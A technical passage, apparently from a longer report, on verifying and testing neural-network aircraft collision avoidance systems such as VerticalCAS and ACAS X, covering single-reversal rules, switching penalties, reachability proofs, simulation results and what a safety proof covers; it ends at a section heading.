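This version of *r* compares only neighbouring advisories, so it misses a reversal with a clear-of-conflict advisory in between. Storing the last direction advised fixes this and enlarges the analysis very little. The three stored advisories already determine the last direction unless all three are clear of conflict, so only that history has to be split into "last direction up", "last direction down" and "no direction yet". Julian and Kochenderfer do not state in either paper how their rule treats a period without an advisory.

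An analysis that works backwards from a collision needs the same memory, but its value at the collision is unknown. Bak and Tran therefore pair every set of collision positions with each of the five possible previous commands, and they define an unsafe path as one whose first decision comes from the clear-of-conflict network. With a reversal rule, their search would also have to try both possible reversal counts at the collision and accept a path as unsafe only if the count is zero where the path begins.

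### The result with a three-second delay

Julian and Kochenderfer tested the rule on the case that had failed, in which the pilot may take up to three seconds to respond. They tracked the number of reversals along with the last three advisories. When the countdown reached zero, the list no longer contained any NMAC cells. The result also covers a pilot who responds immediately, because the model allows for that.

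The proof covers only the nominal pilot accelerations and an intruder in level flight. It does not cover an intruder that starts to climb or descend after the ownship has used its reversal. The published plot shows the moment when horizontal separation is lost. Julian and Kochenderfer write that all their collision avoidance runs converged, which presumably includes this one, but they don't report how long it took or the smallest separation. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the rule leaves a margin of 300 feet or of one foot, as in the run with δ = 5.

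Julian and Kochenderfer's first version of the test is some evidence that the result does not depend on exact accelerations. In that paper, they let the pilot accelerate at 8 to 10.7 feet per second squared after an ordinary advisory, and at up to 4 in either direction under clear of conflict. The run began at 40 seconds with clear of conflict as the previous advisory. Preventing a second reversal again removed every NMAC cell at a countdown of zero.

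For the sensor error failure in HorizontalCAS, they only proposed such a penalty. Trying a hard rule would have taken no new verifier queries, because the advisories for the enlarged boxes were already known. The outcome is hard to predict, because a measurement error could use up the one reversal and force the system to hold a turn that it chose based on a false position.

### Why one reversal breaks the loop

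If a system advises either a climb or a descent at each of ten decisions, there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible sequences of directions. If it may reverse at most once from its current direction, only 11 remain, one with no reversal and one for each decision at which it could reverse. The gap widens quickly as the number of decisions grows. For comparison, the table includes a timer that keeps reversals at least ten decisions apart.

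| Decisions | No limit | At most one reversal | At most two reversals | Ten-decision timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 56 | 11 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 41 | 821 | 2,761 |

With the penalty in place, the advised direction must eventually stop changing, which helps make the system safe. Three seconds after the last reversal, the pilot has no advisory in the old direction left to follow and must accelerate in the advised direction. A small number of sequences would not be enough to make the system safe, since a system that always advised a climb would have only one sequence and could still be unsafe.

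This takes time. The table shows the flight from the earlier example of the delay failure, this time with the rule in force. We assume that the change from climb to descend used up the reversal and that the system keeps the ordinary descend advisory.

| Seconds after the reversal | Height relative to the intruder (ft) | Vertical rate (ft/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50 | 0 |
| 3 | +5 | +36.6 |
| 6 | +60 | 0 |
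| 9 | +5 | −36.6 |
| 12 | −105 | −36.6 |

At three seconds, the rule blocks the network's switch back to a climb, so the ownship passes back through the intruder's altitude and clears the 100-foot band after twelve seconds. If the countdown ran out before then, an NMAC would result.

So the rule works only if no flight gets into this situation with less than about twelve seconds left. The rule doesn't guarantee that. It depends on where the networks' first reversal occurs, so Julian and Kochenderfer had to run the reachability analysis again and could not argue from the number of reversals alone.

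### One cell with and without a reversal left

In one example cell, the intruder is 0 to 10 feet above the ownship and the ownship is climbing at 0 to 2 feet per second. The last three advisories were all "climb", and the verifier has found that the network could advise either a climb or a descent. Under the nominal accelerations, the entry leads to the following cases.

| Count before | Network proposes | System issues | Pilot follows | Intruder's relative altitude one second later (ft) | Count after |
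|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | climb | climb | climb | −8.1 to 3.9 | 0 |
| 0 | descend | descend | descend | 4.1 to 16.1 | 1 |
| 0 | descend | descend | climb | −8.1 to 3.9 | 1 |
| 1 | climb | climb | climb | −8.1 to 3.9 | 1 |
| 1 | descend | climb | climb | −8.1 to 3.9 | 1 |

While the reversal is still available, the ownship can climb or descend, so the analysis has to follow both branches. The third row shows a slow pilot, who has been told to descend but is still climbing. Once the reversal is used, both proposals have the same result, and the descending branch is no longer possible.

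The rule restricts only the system's advice. Suppose the count is 1 because the system reversed a second ago, so the last three advisories, newest first, are climb, descend and descend. The system must now keep advising a climb, but the pilot may keep descending for two more seconds, and the analysis has to include those descents. They end after that because the system can't issue new descend advisories to replace the old ones.

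### The cost of checking a hard rule

Julian and Kochenderfer do not report the overhead of the extra memory. The figures below follow from the definitions and the size of their grid, and are not published measurements.

A hard rule only filters advisories that the verifier has already found, so the verifier can reuse all 52.5 million answers from the nominal analysis without querying the network again. The previous advisory may be one the network would never give in the cell, but computing where it leads takes only arithmetic on the aircraft's motion.

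The list grows to 162 times its length in the nominal analysis. Each second of the countdown has 380 × 43 = 16,340 cells. In the nominal analysis, each cell can appear with nine previous advisories, which makes 147,060 entries. A three-second delay gives each cell 729 possible histories, and the count doubles that to 1,458, which makes 23.8 million entries. A computer can store one yes-or-no mark for each entry in 3 megabytes.

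The true number is smaller if the rule also counts a change between climb and descend as a reversal when clear of conflict comes in between. Before the first reversal, all the climb and descend advisories among the last three must be in the same direction, which leaves 249 histories. After the first reversal, the 128 histories that contain two reversals are impossible, which leaves 601. The total is 850 combinations instead of 1,458, plus the few from splitting the all-clear history.

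Each entry takes little computation. An entry leads to at most nine issued advisories, and the pilot chooses from at most four each time, but the resulting region depends only on the cell and the advisory the pilot follows, so the analyst can compute the 147,060 regions once and look them up. In the underpowered car problem, updating the reachable sets took only a couple of seconds.

Longer delays are the main difficulty, because each extra second multiplies the number of histories by nine. Asmar and Kochenderfer assume a five-second reaction time for a first advisory, which would give 59,049 histories and up to 1.9 billion entries.

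The ACAS X rule for blocked advisories does need new queries, though not many. If the last direction was up, the four downward advisories are excluded, and the verifier has to find which of the other five could score highest. The clear-of-conflict network needs this check for both directions. The checks take about 33 million queries in total, or three and a half CPU-hours at the speed of the nominal analysis. Cells where no reversal can occur need no check, so the actual number would be lower. Verification is therefore practical for an analyst who prefers the ACAS X rule for operational reasons.

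### Checking a finite penalty

Filtering is not enough when the penalty is finite, because whether the system reverses depends on how far apart the scores are. But the same verifiers can still handle the problem. This also follows from the definitions, though Julian and Kochenderfer don't work it out in either paper.

The last layer of each network multiplies the final hidden values *x<sub>L</sub>* by a matrix of weights *W<sub>L</sub>* and adds a constant to each score, the bias *b<sub>L</sub>*. Unlike the hidden layers, it has no ReLU. For a given memory state *m*, the penalty subtracts a fixed amount *P*(*m*, *a*) from the score of each advisory. Writing all the scores together gives:

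$$\tilde Q(s,\cdot) - P(m,\cdot) = W_L x_L + \big(b_L - P(m,\cdot)\big)$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary ReLU network with the same weights and a different bias in its last layer. The analyst changes the nine bias values and runs the usual verification query.

The penalty should not make verification less precise either. Li and colleagues explain that α,β-CROWN treats a linear layer with an added constant exactly, so all its approximation error comes from the hidden units. Suppose α,β-CROWN has shown that, throughout a cell, the score for "descend" minus the score for "climb" lies between −0.02 and 0.04. Without a penalty, the analysis has to allow both actions. A penalty of 0.05 on the reversal shifts the range to between −0.07 and −0.01, which rules out the descent. A penalty of 0.03 shifts it to between −0.05 and 0.01, so the analysis still has to allow both.

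The example also suggests how to try many penalties with little computation. If the analyst stores the range for each of the 36 pairs of advisories, a new penalty only shifts the ranges, and most cells need no further query. The analyst can send the cells that remain in doubt back to the verifier.

Without such stored ranges, each distinct set of penalties requires its own queries. If the penalty is either on or off, as in ACAS X during the first ten seconds after an advisory, every network has two sets, which doubles the total to 105 million queries and about 11 CPU-hours. A penalty that fades second by second over ten seconds has eleven sets, including zero, and would take about 61 CPU-hours. The list must also record the age of the last advisory, which can make it up to eleven times as long.

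The penalty has to be the same everywhere in a cell. If it applies only when the intruder is within 200 feet vertically, for example, a grid line should run at 200 feet. Otherwise the analysis has to allow the advisories from both cases. The penalty also has to match the scale of the network's outputs, so if the developers rescaled the scores for training, they have to rescale the penalty too.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how ACAS X averages the table's scores over its weighted sample states and adds online costs during the lookup. Because the weights add up to one, subtracting a constant penalty from the average is the same as subtracting it from every sample state's score, so the bias argument still holds. The argument would fail if the penalty varied from one sample state to another.

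### Errors that void the proof

The proof applies only to a system whose memory changes exactly as it does in the analysis. A small mistake in the flight software can make the memory change differently without visibly affecting most encounters.

The easiest mistake to make is storing the wrong advisory. Suppose the system has used its one reversal, the network proposes a descent, and the rule issues a climb instead. The software should store the climb. If it stores the proposed descent, then a second later it consults the network for a previous advisory of "descend", which will probably propose a descent again. This matches the stored advisory, so the system doesn't count it as a reversal, and the pilot receives the forbidden second reversal one second late.

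The order of operations also matters. In JuliaReach's code for VerticalCAS, the old advisory selects the network, then the old and new advisories together determine the pilot's acceleration, and only after that the new advisory replaces the old one. In this model, a pilot climbing at 30 feet per second who first receives "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" accelerates at 9.4 feet per second squared, even though the aircraft is already climbing fast enough. If the replacement came one line earlier, the code would treat the advisory as a repeat and set the acceleration to zero. In a reversal check, the same mistake would compare each advisory with itself and never detect a reversal.

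Other errors concern the count and the timing:

- The software resets the count at every clear of conflict, or whenever the tracker briefly loses the intruder. The number of reversals is then unlimited.
- It counts a first alert or a strengthening as a reversal. The system becomes stricter than the analysis assumed, but the proof is void all the same, because the system may hold a climb in a cell where the analysis considered only a descent.
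- It starts an encounter with a count or an advisory left over from a previous intruder, while the analysis started from zero and clear of conflict.
- It makes two decisions a second. Three stored advisories then cover a delay of only a second and a half.

A slow computer uses up part of the permitted delay. In the model of Clavière and colleagues, a command takes effect one period after the measurement it is based on. If VerticalCAS worked the same way, the pilot would have only two of the three seconds left.

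Developers can test the reversal rule in every possible case, which is impossible for the network. The rule's result depends on the last advisory, the count and the network's proposal, so there are only 9 × 2 × 9 = 162 cases, or 198 if the software also stores the last direction during clear of conflict. For each case, a test can compare the issued advisory and the updated memory with those in the analysis. Resets and timing need separate tests because these cases don't cover them.

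## Measuring the benefits and harms of a switching penalty

A safety proof doesn't show how often a penalty helps or hurts in ordinary traffic, or what happens when pilots break the proof's assumptions. Julian and Kochenderfer report only the reachability result for their single-reversal rule. The most detailed published figures on penalising reversals come from simulations that Asmar and Kochenderfer ran in 2013 of the table-based ACAS X, and from a larger companion test in Asmar's thesis.

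### The 2013 simulations

Asmar and Kochenderfer generated 500,000 encounters from a statistical model of US air traffic. Both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system, and the simulated pilots took the usual five seconds to respond to a first advisory and three seconds to respond to later ones.

The coordination rules give one aircraft, the *master*, priority over the other, the *slave*. If the slave alerts first, the master's first advisory must be compatible with the slave's, but the master may reverse later, and the slave must then reverse too. Each encounter therefore ran twice, with the roles exchanged in the second run, so that the results would not depend on which aircraft had the lower address.

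The penalty of most interest here bans reversals by the master for ten seconds after a message from the slave and applies within 200 feet vertically.

The timing of the encounter described earlier, in which the master reversed twice, shows why the ban helps. At 26 seconds, the master receives a descend advisory and the slave, which is descending towards it, receives a climb advisory. The slave's pilot reacts five seconds later, so at 32 seconds the slave has been pulling up for only one second. At a quarter of gravity, its vertical rate has changed by 8 feet per second, and it is 4 feet higher than it would otherwise have been. Asmar assumes that equipped aircraft report their altitude in steps of 25 feet, and the slave must pull up for about two and a half seconds to gain that much.

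The master's tracker still shows the slave descending fast. The score table adds to the problem because it was optimised for an intruder with no collision avoidance system. Climbing over the slave now scores better than staying below it, so the master reverses to a climb. But the slave is levelling off and no longer getting out of the way. The master reverses back to a descent, and the aircraft pass 35 feet apart vertically. With the ban, the master instead strengthens its descent at 32 seconds, and the vertical separation is 385 feet.

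### Results over all encounters

The table below converts the main results of Asmar and Kochenderfer to counts per million encounters. Without a collision avoidance system, about 2,950 of these encounters would end in an NMAC. An *induced* NMAC happens only because of the system, while an *unresolved* one happens with or without it. A *restart* is a new advisory within 20 seconds of the last one.

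| | Basic coordination | Plus compatible first advisory | Plus all other online costs | TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 0.0107 | 0.00591 | 0.00326 | 0.00881 |
| Induced NMACs | 19.7 | 13.3 | 6.2 | 18.2 |
| Unresolved NMACs | 11.8 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 7.7 |
| Encounters with a reversal | 7,540 | 2,670 | 2,390 | 5,550 |
| Encounters with a restart | 958 | 1,300 | 631 | 9,950 |
| Encounters with a strengthened advisory | 4,160 | 4,150 | 4,700 | 13,600 |

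The last step for ACAS X, from the second column to the third, lowers the risk ratio by 45%. About nine tenths of the improvement comes from fewer induced NMACs, as one would expect from a penalty that stops the system from creating danger with its own advisories. Restarts fall by half. Strengthened advisories rise by 13%, probably because the system often strengthens an advisory when it is not allowed to reverse it, as in the encounter above.

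Reversals fall by only 10%. The rule about the first advisory had already removed most of them, and the ban doesn't prevent those that coordination forces on the slave. In Asmar's test of the full scheme, the slave reversed in about 1,990 encounters per million and the master in 110. The gain in safety therefore seems to come from preventing a small number of dangerous reversals.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the ban. The third column includes every online cost, including the ordinary penalties on switching and restarting, and the restart penalty alone could explain the drop in restarts. In their robustness tests, Asmar and Kochenderfer describe the comparison version as lacking only the ban. But its risk ratio under normal conditions is 0.00591, the same as that of the version they earlier described as also lacking the other online costs.

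The thesis comes closer to isolating the penalty's effect. Asmar simulated 1.33 million encounters with one set of coordination rules, then added a temporary penalty on switching after a message from the other aircraft. The risk ratio fell by 37%, from 0.00292 to 0.00185, and the induced part of it fell by almost half. He also built a version that handled most of the coordination in the optimisation and used a table five times as large. With the temporary penalty added, that version's risk ratio was 0.00183, so handling the coordination at run time was almost as safe.

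Neither document gives error margins for these figures. If the simulations had sampled the traffic evenly, a million runs would have produced about 17 NMACs without the extra penalties and 10 with them, which is too few to be sure of the size of the effect. Asmar used importance sampling, which simulates close encounters more often and gives each one less weight, so the simulations probably produced more NMACs than that. Chance is also an unlikely explanation because two different sets of encounters gave similar reductions.

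### Slow and unresponsive pilots

Asmar and Kochenderfer tested how much the ban depends on the other pilot's cooperation by changing the behaviour of one pilot at a time. A slow pilot took seven seconds to react to the first advisory and five to later ones. An unresponsive pilot ignored all advisories. The table gives the risk ratios.

| Pilot behaviour | TCAS | ACAS X without the ban | ACAS X with the ban | Change due to the ban |
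|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | 0.00881 | 0.00591 | 0.00326 | −45% |
| Master slow | 0.0125 | 0.0128 | 0.00743 | −42% |
| Slave slow | 0.0115 | 0.0135 | 0.00795 | −41% |
| Master unresponsive | 0.0743 | 0.0392 | 0.0380 | −3% |
| Slave unresponsive | 0.0514 | 0.0249 | 0.0289 | +16% |

The penalty helps about as much with slow pilots as it does normally. It also changes how ACAS X compares with TCAS, since ACAS X without the penalty did slightly worse than TCAS when either pilot was slow.

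The last row contradicts the accompanying text. Asmar and Kochenderfer write that ACAS X with all the added costs did better than both alternatives in every scenario, but when the slave is unresponsive, their table gives 0.0289 with the ban and 0.0249 without it. They also describe the two results for this case as very similar, which fits the numbers better, though the version with the ban still did worse.

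The difference could be a misprint or chance, but it follows the pattern expected of a real effect. Induced NMACs contribute 0.0162 to the risk ratio with the ban and 0.0123 without it, while unresolved NMACs contribute almost the same amount in both cases (0.0127 and 0.0126). Almost all the extra NMACs are therefore ones that would not have happened without the system. The ban should also do most harm in this case, because the slave's system announces a manoeuvre that its pilot never makes, and the master holds its course because it relies on that manoeuvre.

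If the figures are accurate, the ban lowers the risk ratio by 0.00265 when both pilots respond and raises it by 0.0040 when the slave's pilot does not. If the master's pilot always responds, the ban still lowers the average risk ratio as long as fewer than about 40% of slave pilots ignore their advisories. If 10% ignore them, the average risk ratio is 0.0058 with the ban and 0.0078 without it, and half of the 0.0058 comes from encounters in which the slave's pilot does not respond.

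Asmar tried to reduce the harm with an exception. His version stores the intruder's vertical rate when its message changes, and allows a reversal if the intruder then manoeuvres in the wrong direction. This may not help with a pilot who keeps flying as before, because there is no new manoeuvre to detect. In his test with an unresponsive slave, the risk ratio of ACAS X was 55% of TCAS's, compared with 56% with the ban and 48% without it in the earlier table. The exception does not appear to have removed the harm caused by the ban, although the two tests used different encounters and offline costs.

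### When the reversal comes too late

A hypothetical encounter shows the harm a delay can do. The master is descending at 25 feet per second (1,500 feet per minute), and its advisory is to continue descending. The slave is 140 feet above it, descending at 35 feet per second. The slave's system advises a climb, but its pilot ignores the advisory. The aircraft will reach the same horizontal position in 14 seconds. After four seconds, the master's system detects that the slave is not climbing. The master's pilot takes three seconds to react to any new advisory, then accelerates at a third of gravity.

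| What the master's system does | Vertical separation after 14 seconds (ft) |
|---|---|
| Keeps the descend advisory | 0 |
| Reverses to a climb after 4 seconds | 233 |
| Reverses after 10 seconds, when the ban ends | 5 |
| Strengthens the descent to 2,500 feet per minute after 4 seconds | 104 |

The reversal at ten seconds is useless because the pilot has only one second left to act on it. Strengthening the advisory avoids an NMAC by 4 feet, so a ban on reversals should still allow other changes. Strengthening has limits, though, since a slightly faster slave aircraft would still have come within 100 feet.

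Such vertical chases have happened. According to EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), an older version of TCAS often failed to reverse in time when a late air traffic control instruction made the intruder manoeuvre against the advisory. After events including the 2002 mid-air collision at Überlingen, Germany, Europe required a new version that reverses in time.

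The designer of a penalty has to choose between two errors. A system that reverses too readily does so before its tracker has detected a manoeuvre, as in the 35-foot encounter, while one that waits too long keeps waiting for a manoeuvre that never comes. The master can't tell these situations apart during the first few seconds. A good ban therefore lasts as long as the tracker needs to distinguish them, and a better tracker would allow a shorter ban.

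### When the system drops its advice

A penalty on reversing can make a slave withdraw its advice when the master's message rules out the direction the slave chose. In the following invented example, the message has ruled out a climb, and a descent scores clearly better than no advisory in the slave's table.

| | Descend | Clear of conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table cost | 0.070 | 0.100 | Descend |
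| With a penalty of 0.05 on both changes | 0.120 | 0.150 | Descend |
| With the penalty on reversing raised to 0.10 | 0.170 | 0.150 | Clear of conflict |

In the third row, the pilot hears that the conflict is over while the other aircraft is still approaching. Asmar adds that the system may soon issue the opposite advisory after all, which would confuse the pilot.

Asmar and Kochenderfer warn that the switching penalty may weigh more heavily on the reversal than on clear of conflict. Their published online penalties are equal for the two changes, so they cannot make the system favor clear of conflict over a reversal. The table can, because it includes an offline penalty for reversing. Their temporary ban on clear of conflict works in either case. A designer who raises the penalty on reversals should recheck this choice.

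### Later tests of complete systems

Later tests compare finished systems, so they cannot isolate the effect of a single penalty, such as one on reversals. EUROCONTROL compared ACAS Xa with TCAS in European traffic and found an overall risk ratio of 3.7% to 4.2% for ACAS Xa and 4.9% for TCAS. ACAS Xa also had a lower risk ratio when both aircraft were equipped and one pilot did not respond, at 2.1% compared with 3.9% for TCAS.

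In encounters taken from radar recordings, ACAS Xa reversed more than twice as often as TCAS against unequipped intruders. Against equipped ones it seemed to reverse less often than TCAS, and a larger set of simulated encounters confirmed both trends. This pattern would be expected if ACAS Xa holds back from reversing only when the other aircraft has announced its intentions. However, between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, ACAS Xa induced more NMACs than TCAS in encounters between equipped aircraft. EUROCONTROL traced them to vertical chases in which a level-off advisory made the aircraft cross in altitude, and found that this happened only when ACAS Xa was the master. It did not test whether a restriction on the master's reversals contributed.

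### A test plan

The basic comparison runs every encounter twice, once with the penalty on and once with it off, and keeps everything else the same, including the random sensor errors. If the system has several penalties, the tester should also switch them on one at a time, which would have settled what caused the 2013 results. For a neural network, a third set of runs with the original score table separates the effect of the penalty from errors made in compressing the table into the network.

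The risk ratio alone is not a sufficient measure. Holland and colleagues found that all nine versions of ACAS X in their tuning programme had a substantially lower risk ratio than TCAS, including the first, which produced excessive reversals. By the last version, reversals were 68% below TCAS according to their text (65% in their summary table), while strengthened advisories were 6% above. Most of the definitions below come from EUROCONTROL's validation.

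| Measure | Definition | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Induced NMACs | NMACs that would not have happened without the system | The penalty blocks reversals the aircraft needs |
| Efficient reversals | Reversals that bring the aircraft at least 100 feet above or below the intruder | Reversals come too late |
| Unnecessary reversals | Reversals without which the aircraft would still have had enough separation | The penalty is too weak |
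| Repeated reversals | More than one reversal on the same aircraft | The system can still go back and forth |
| Early clear of conflict | Clear of conflict more than 3 seconds before the closest approach | The system drops its advice |
| Split sequences | More than one clear of conflict for the same intruder | The system drops its advice and starts again |
| Quick second advisories | A second advisory less than 3 seconds after the first | The system doesn't wait for the pilot |
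| Strengthened advisories | A higher vertical rate in the same direction | Blocked reversals become harsher manoeuvres |

The encounters should include ordinary traffic, to show how often the penalty matters, and a separate set of vertical chases, which are too rare in ordinary traffic to be tested well. In some chases, the intruder should change course just after the first advisory, when most of the ban remains. The intruder should be unequipped in some runs and carry the same system or TCAS in others. When both aircraft are equipped, each should be the master in some runs and the slave in others. When Asmar and Kochenderfer paired ACAS X with TCAS, the risk ratio was 0.00371 with ACAS X as the master and 0.00290 with it as the slave.

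Pilot behaviour deserves at least as much variety as the geometry. Stroeve (2023), in *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?*, found that unresponsive pilots add far more risk than separates TCAS from ACAS Xa. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note* (2019) describes two pilot models for European validation, one that responds as the system expects and one that covers the broader range of responses seen in practice. A test of a switching penalty should use both and add these cases:

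- One pilot, and then both, react several seconds late.
- One pilot ignores every advisory, first as the master and then as the slave.
- One pilot manoeuvres in the opposite direction to the advisory, which the 2013 tests left out.
- One pilot follows the first advisory but ignores the reversal.

Random variation matters too. *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2024) found that small sensor errors could greatly change the outcome of ACAS Xu simulations. In some geometries, and with some simulated pilot behaviours, the remotely piloted aircraft oscillated and never passed each other. A simulation that stops shortly after the expected closest approach could miss this, so some runs should continue until the aircraft have separated.

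The tester should judge the penalty by the encounters whose outcome it changed. If it prevents 20 NMACs and causes 5, the chance of a split at least this favourable from luck alone is about 0.2%. The tester should also replay the 5 to see which reversals the penalty should have allowed. When the system is already good, collecting enough of these cases can take many runs. EUROCONTROL simulated 6.6 million encounters between equipped aircraft at 5,000 to 13,500 feet to establish that the risk ratio was higher with ACAS Xa (0.40% to 0.46%) than with TCAS (0.36%).

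## Checking what the safety proof covers

In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer proved VerticalCAS safe for a pilot who obeys at once and an intruder in level flight. Five years later, another group examined eight VerticalCAS networks, also with a level intruder, and found six of them unsafe. Both results can be right, because the two groups checked different networks and made different assumptions about pilots and starting states. Anyone assessing such a proof needs to know which network it applies to, how the aircraft may move, where encounters may start, which decisions it includes and how much time it covers.

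### Two verdicts on VerticalCAS

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, started from a *control envelope* instead of computing reachable sets. A control envelope is a rule, already proved safe, that defines which decisions are allowed in each state. If a network makes only allowed decisions, the envelope's safety proof also applies to the network.

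One of their test cases is a car approaching another from behind. Let *p* be the gap, *w* the closing speed and *B* the hardest possible braking. The car can still avoid a crash as long as:

$$2Bp \ge w^2$$

This condition is an *invariant*, which means that every allowed decision keeps it true until the next decision, a time *T* later. Full braking is always allowed. Keeping the same speed is allowed only if the car could still stop afterwards:

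$$2B(p - Tw) > w^2$$

In the model, *B* is 100 and *T* is 0.1. At a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25, full braking takes 25²/200 = 3.1 units of distance, so the car can still stop. If it keeps its speed until the next decision, the gap shrinks to 2.5 and a crash becomes unavoidable, so the network has to brake now. One of the networks that Teuber and colleagues trained makes a wrong decision near this state, and the simulated car crashes.

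The verifier has to prove one statement about single decisions, where *g*(*s*) is the network's decision in state *s*:

$$\text{for every } s:\quad \text{invariant}(s) \;\rightarrow\; \text{allowed}\big(s, g(s)\big)$$

Because every allowed decision keeps the system inside the invariant, the result holds for unlimited time without requiring a list of cells to converge. The envelope's own proof uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that combine decisions with continuous motion. For VerticalCAS, Teuber and colleagues took the envelope from Jeannin and colleagues' work on ACAS X.

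The envelope's boundaries are curves, which ordinary network verifiers cannot handle. Teuber and colleagues enclose each curve between straight lines and use a verifier to list every region where the network seems to break the rule. In each region the network is a linear function, so a solver for polynomial formulas can check the region against the true curve. This check was essential for the "do not climb" network, because all of its apparent counterexamples were spurious.

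| Previous advisory | Verdict | Counterexample regions | Computing time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | safe | none | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthened descent, 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthened climb, 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
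| Strengthened descent, 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthened climb, 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

The number of regions does not measure how dangerous a network is. Each region is one linear piece of the network, so a network with many small pieces near a boundary produces many regions even if their total area is small. The bad decisions in a region also may not all end in collisions, because the network might correct one a second later.

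Some of these decisions end in an NMAC. In one published example, the ownship has been told to climb, the network reverses to a strengthened descent, and an NMAC follows six seconds later. To see how this can happen, using invented numbers, suppose the ownship is 30 feet above a level intruder and climbing at 25 feet per second, six seconds before the two aircraft pass. If it keeps climbing, it passes 180 feet above the intruder. If it reverses at a third of gravity to a descent of 25 feet per second, it takes 4.7 seconds to return to its starting height and passes within 4 feet of the intruder's altitude. The single-reversal rule would not prevent this unless the system had already used its reversal.

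### Which network

The VerticalCAS networks in the 2019 proof have five hidden layers of 25 units. Teuber and colleagues checked networks from an earlier version, which have six layers of 45 units. Both sets approximate a VerticalCAS score table, but a proof about one set does not apply to the other, because networks that agree in almost every state can differ in the few that matter for safety.

The effect can be large in ACAS sXu, the variant for small unmanned aircraft. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues trained 50 networks on the horizontal score table of an early prototype. The networks pick the table's advisory in 94.4% of states. The team ran the reachability analysis on both the networks and the table, letting every turn rate deviate by up to 0.1 degrees per second. The analysis proved that the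 networks keep the aircraft at least 819 feet apart. For the table it could prove only 410 feet, less than the 500 feet required.

The networks passed, but the table they were copied from did not. The table may still be safe, since approximation errors may explain why it didn't pass. An assessor therefore can't accept evidence about a table as evidence about its network, or the reverse. Nor can an assessor rely on earlier evidence after any later change, such as retraining the network or rounding its inputs.

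### How the aircraft may move

The 2019 and 2024 analyses also make different assumptions about how pilots respond. In the nominal 2019 proof, the pilot accelerates at exactly 12.2 feet per second squared after an ordinary advisory. Teuber and colleagues require at least a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared, and set no maximum. But the 2019 proof still held when Julian and Kochenderfer widened the range to between 7.2 and 17.2, so weaker pilot acceleration alone probably doesn't explain the different results.

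The assumption that the intruder flies level matters more. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, they found counterexamples even for the two networks they had proved safe with a level intruder. In one counterexample, the network changes its advice from "do not climb" to a climb, and a near mid-air collision (NMAC) follows.

A strong advisory in ACAS sXu means a turn of 3.0 degrees per second, but the reachability analysis assumes 3.5. An aircraft that follows the advisory exactly therefore turns at a rate that the nominal proof does not cover. The analysis would have to allow a deviation of 0.5 degrees per second to include it, and whether it can do so depends on where encounters start.

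The result can also depend on which speeds are checked. Bak and Tran found real collisions with the ACAS Xu prototype networks when they searched the full range of speeds. They expected a fast ownship to be able to avoid such collisions, so they repeated the backward search for ownship speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. All 3.7 million cases passed with the rounded controller, and the check took about 32 minutes. The check failed between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and the original networks led to a collision at 964 feet per second.

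Simulation would have been misleading about which speeds are safe. In 150 million random encounters at equal altitude, Bak and Tran saw no collision with an ownship faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision with the ownship flying at 882 feet per second.

### Where encounters may start

The starting states are probably the most important difference between the two VerticalCAS results. In the 2019 proof, an encounter starts 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, or later with the intruder at the edge of the altitude range, 3,000 feet above or below. The network has time to act before the situation becomes critical, and it may never enter the states where it would make bad decisions.

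Teuber and colleagues allow an encounter to start in any state where the envelope can still guarantee safety. It may begin with six seconds left and the ownship already climbing at up to 100 feet per second, even if the network's own advice could not have led there. The grid in the 2019 analysis stops at a vertical rate of about 42 feet per second, so a network can be safe from every start in that analysis and still fail from one that Teuber and colleagues include.

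Which analysis is more relevant depends on how the system will be used. If its sensors reliably detect every intruder early, the narrower set of starts is realistic. If an intruder can appear late, or the pilot may ignore the system for a while because of another aircraft, an assessor should ask for a proof that includes late starts.

For ACAS sXu, Irfan and colleagues changed only the starting conditions and the permitted deviation. In one set of runs, the aircraft start 100 seconds from losing vertical separation, and the intruder can be at any horizontal position, even directly above or below the ownship. In the other, both aircraft start at the same altitude, with the intruder at the maximum horizontal distance. The table shows the horizontal separation that the analysis could prove for the networks.

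| Permitted deviation in turn rate (degrees per second) | Starts at any horizontal position (ft) | Starts at the same altitude, far away (ft) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2,601 |
| 0.1 | 819 | 2,545 |
| 0.2 | 475 | 2,438 |
| 0.5 | not reported | 820 |

With a turn-rate deviation of 0.2 degrees per second, whether the proof succeeds depends entirely on where the aircraft start. It fails if the intruder may start above or below. For aircraft that start far apart at the same altitude, the last row shows that the analysis still proves 820 feet with a deviation of 0.5, which is large enough to include the true strong turn of 3.0 degrees per second. This resolves the mismatch in turn rates, but only for that type of encounter. Irfan and colleagues suspect that starts above or below cause difficulties for the method itself, which a finer grid might reduce. A finer grid had already helped with their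 nominal proof, which was inconclusive with 6.9 million cells and succeeded with 34.6 million.

Leaving out the most difficult starting states can make an unsafe controller look safe. Teuber and colleagues tried to reproduce their car result with NNV, a reachability tool that cannot handle the invariant's curved boundary. They had to approximate the starting set with a smaller set inside it, which left out the states closest to an unavoidable crash. With one choice of settings, NNV then "verified" the network that crashes.

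### Which decisions

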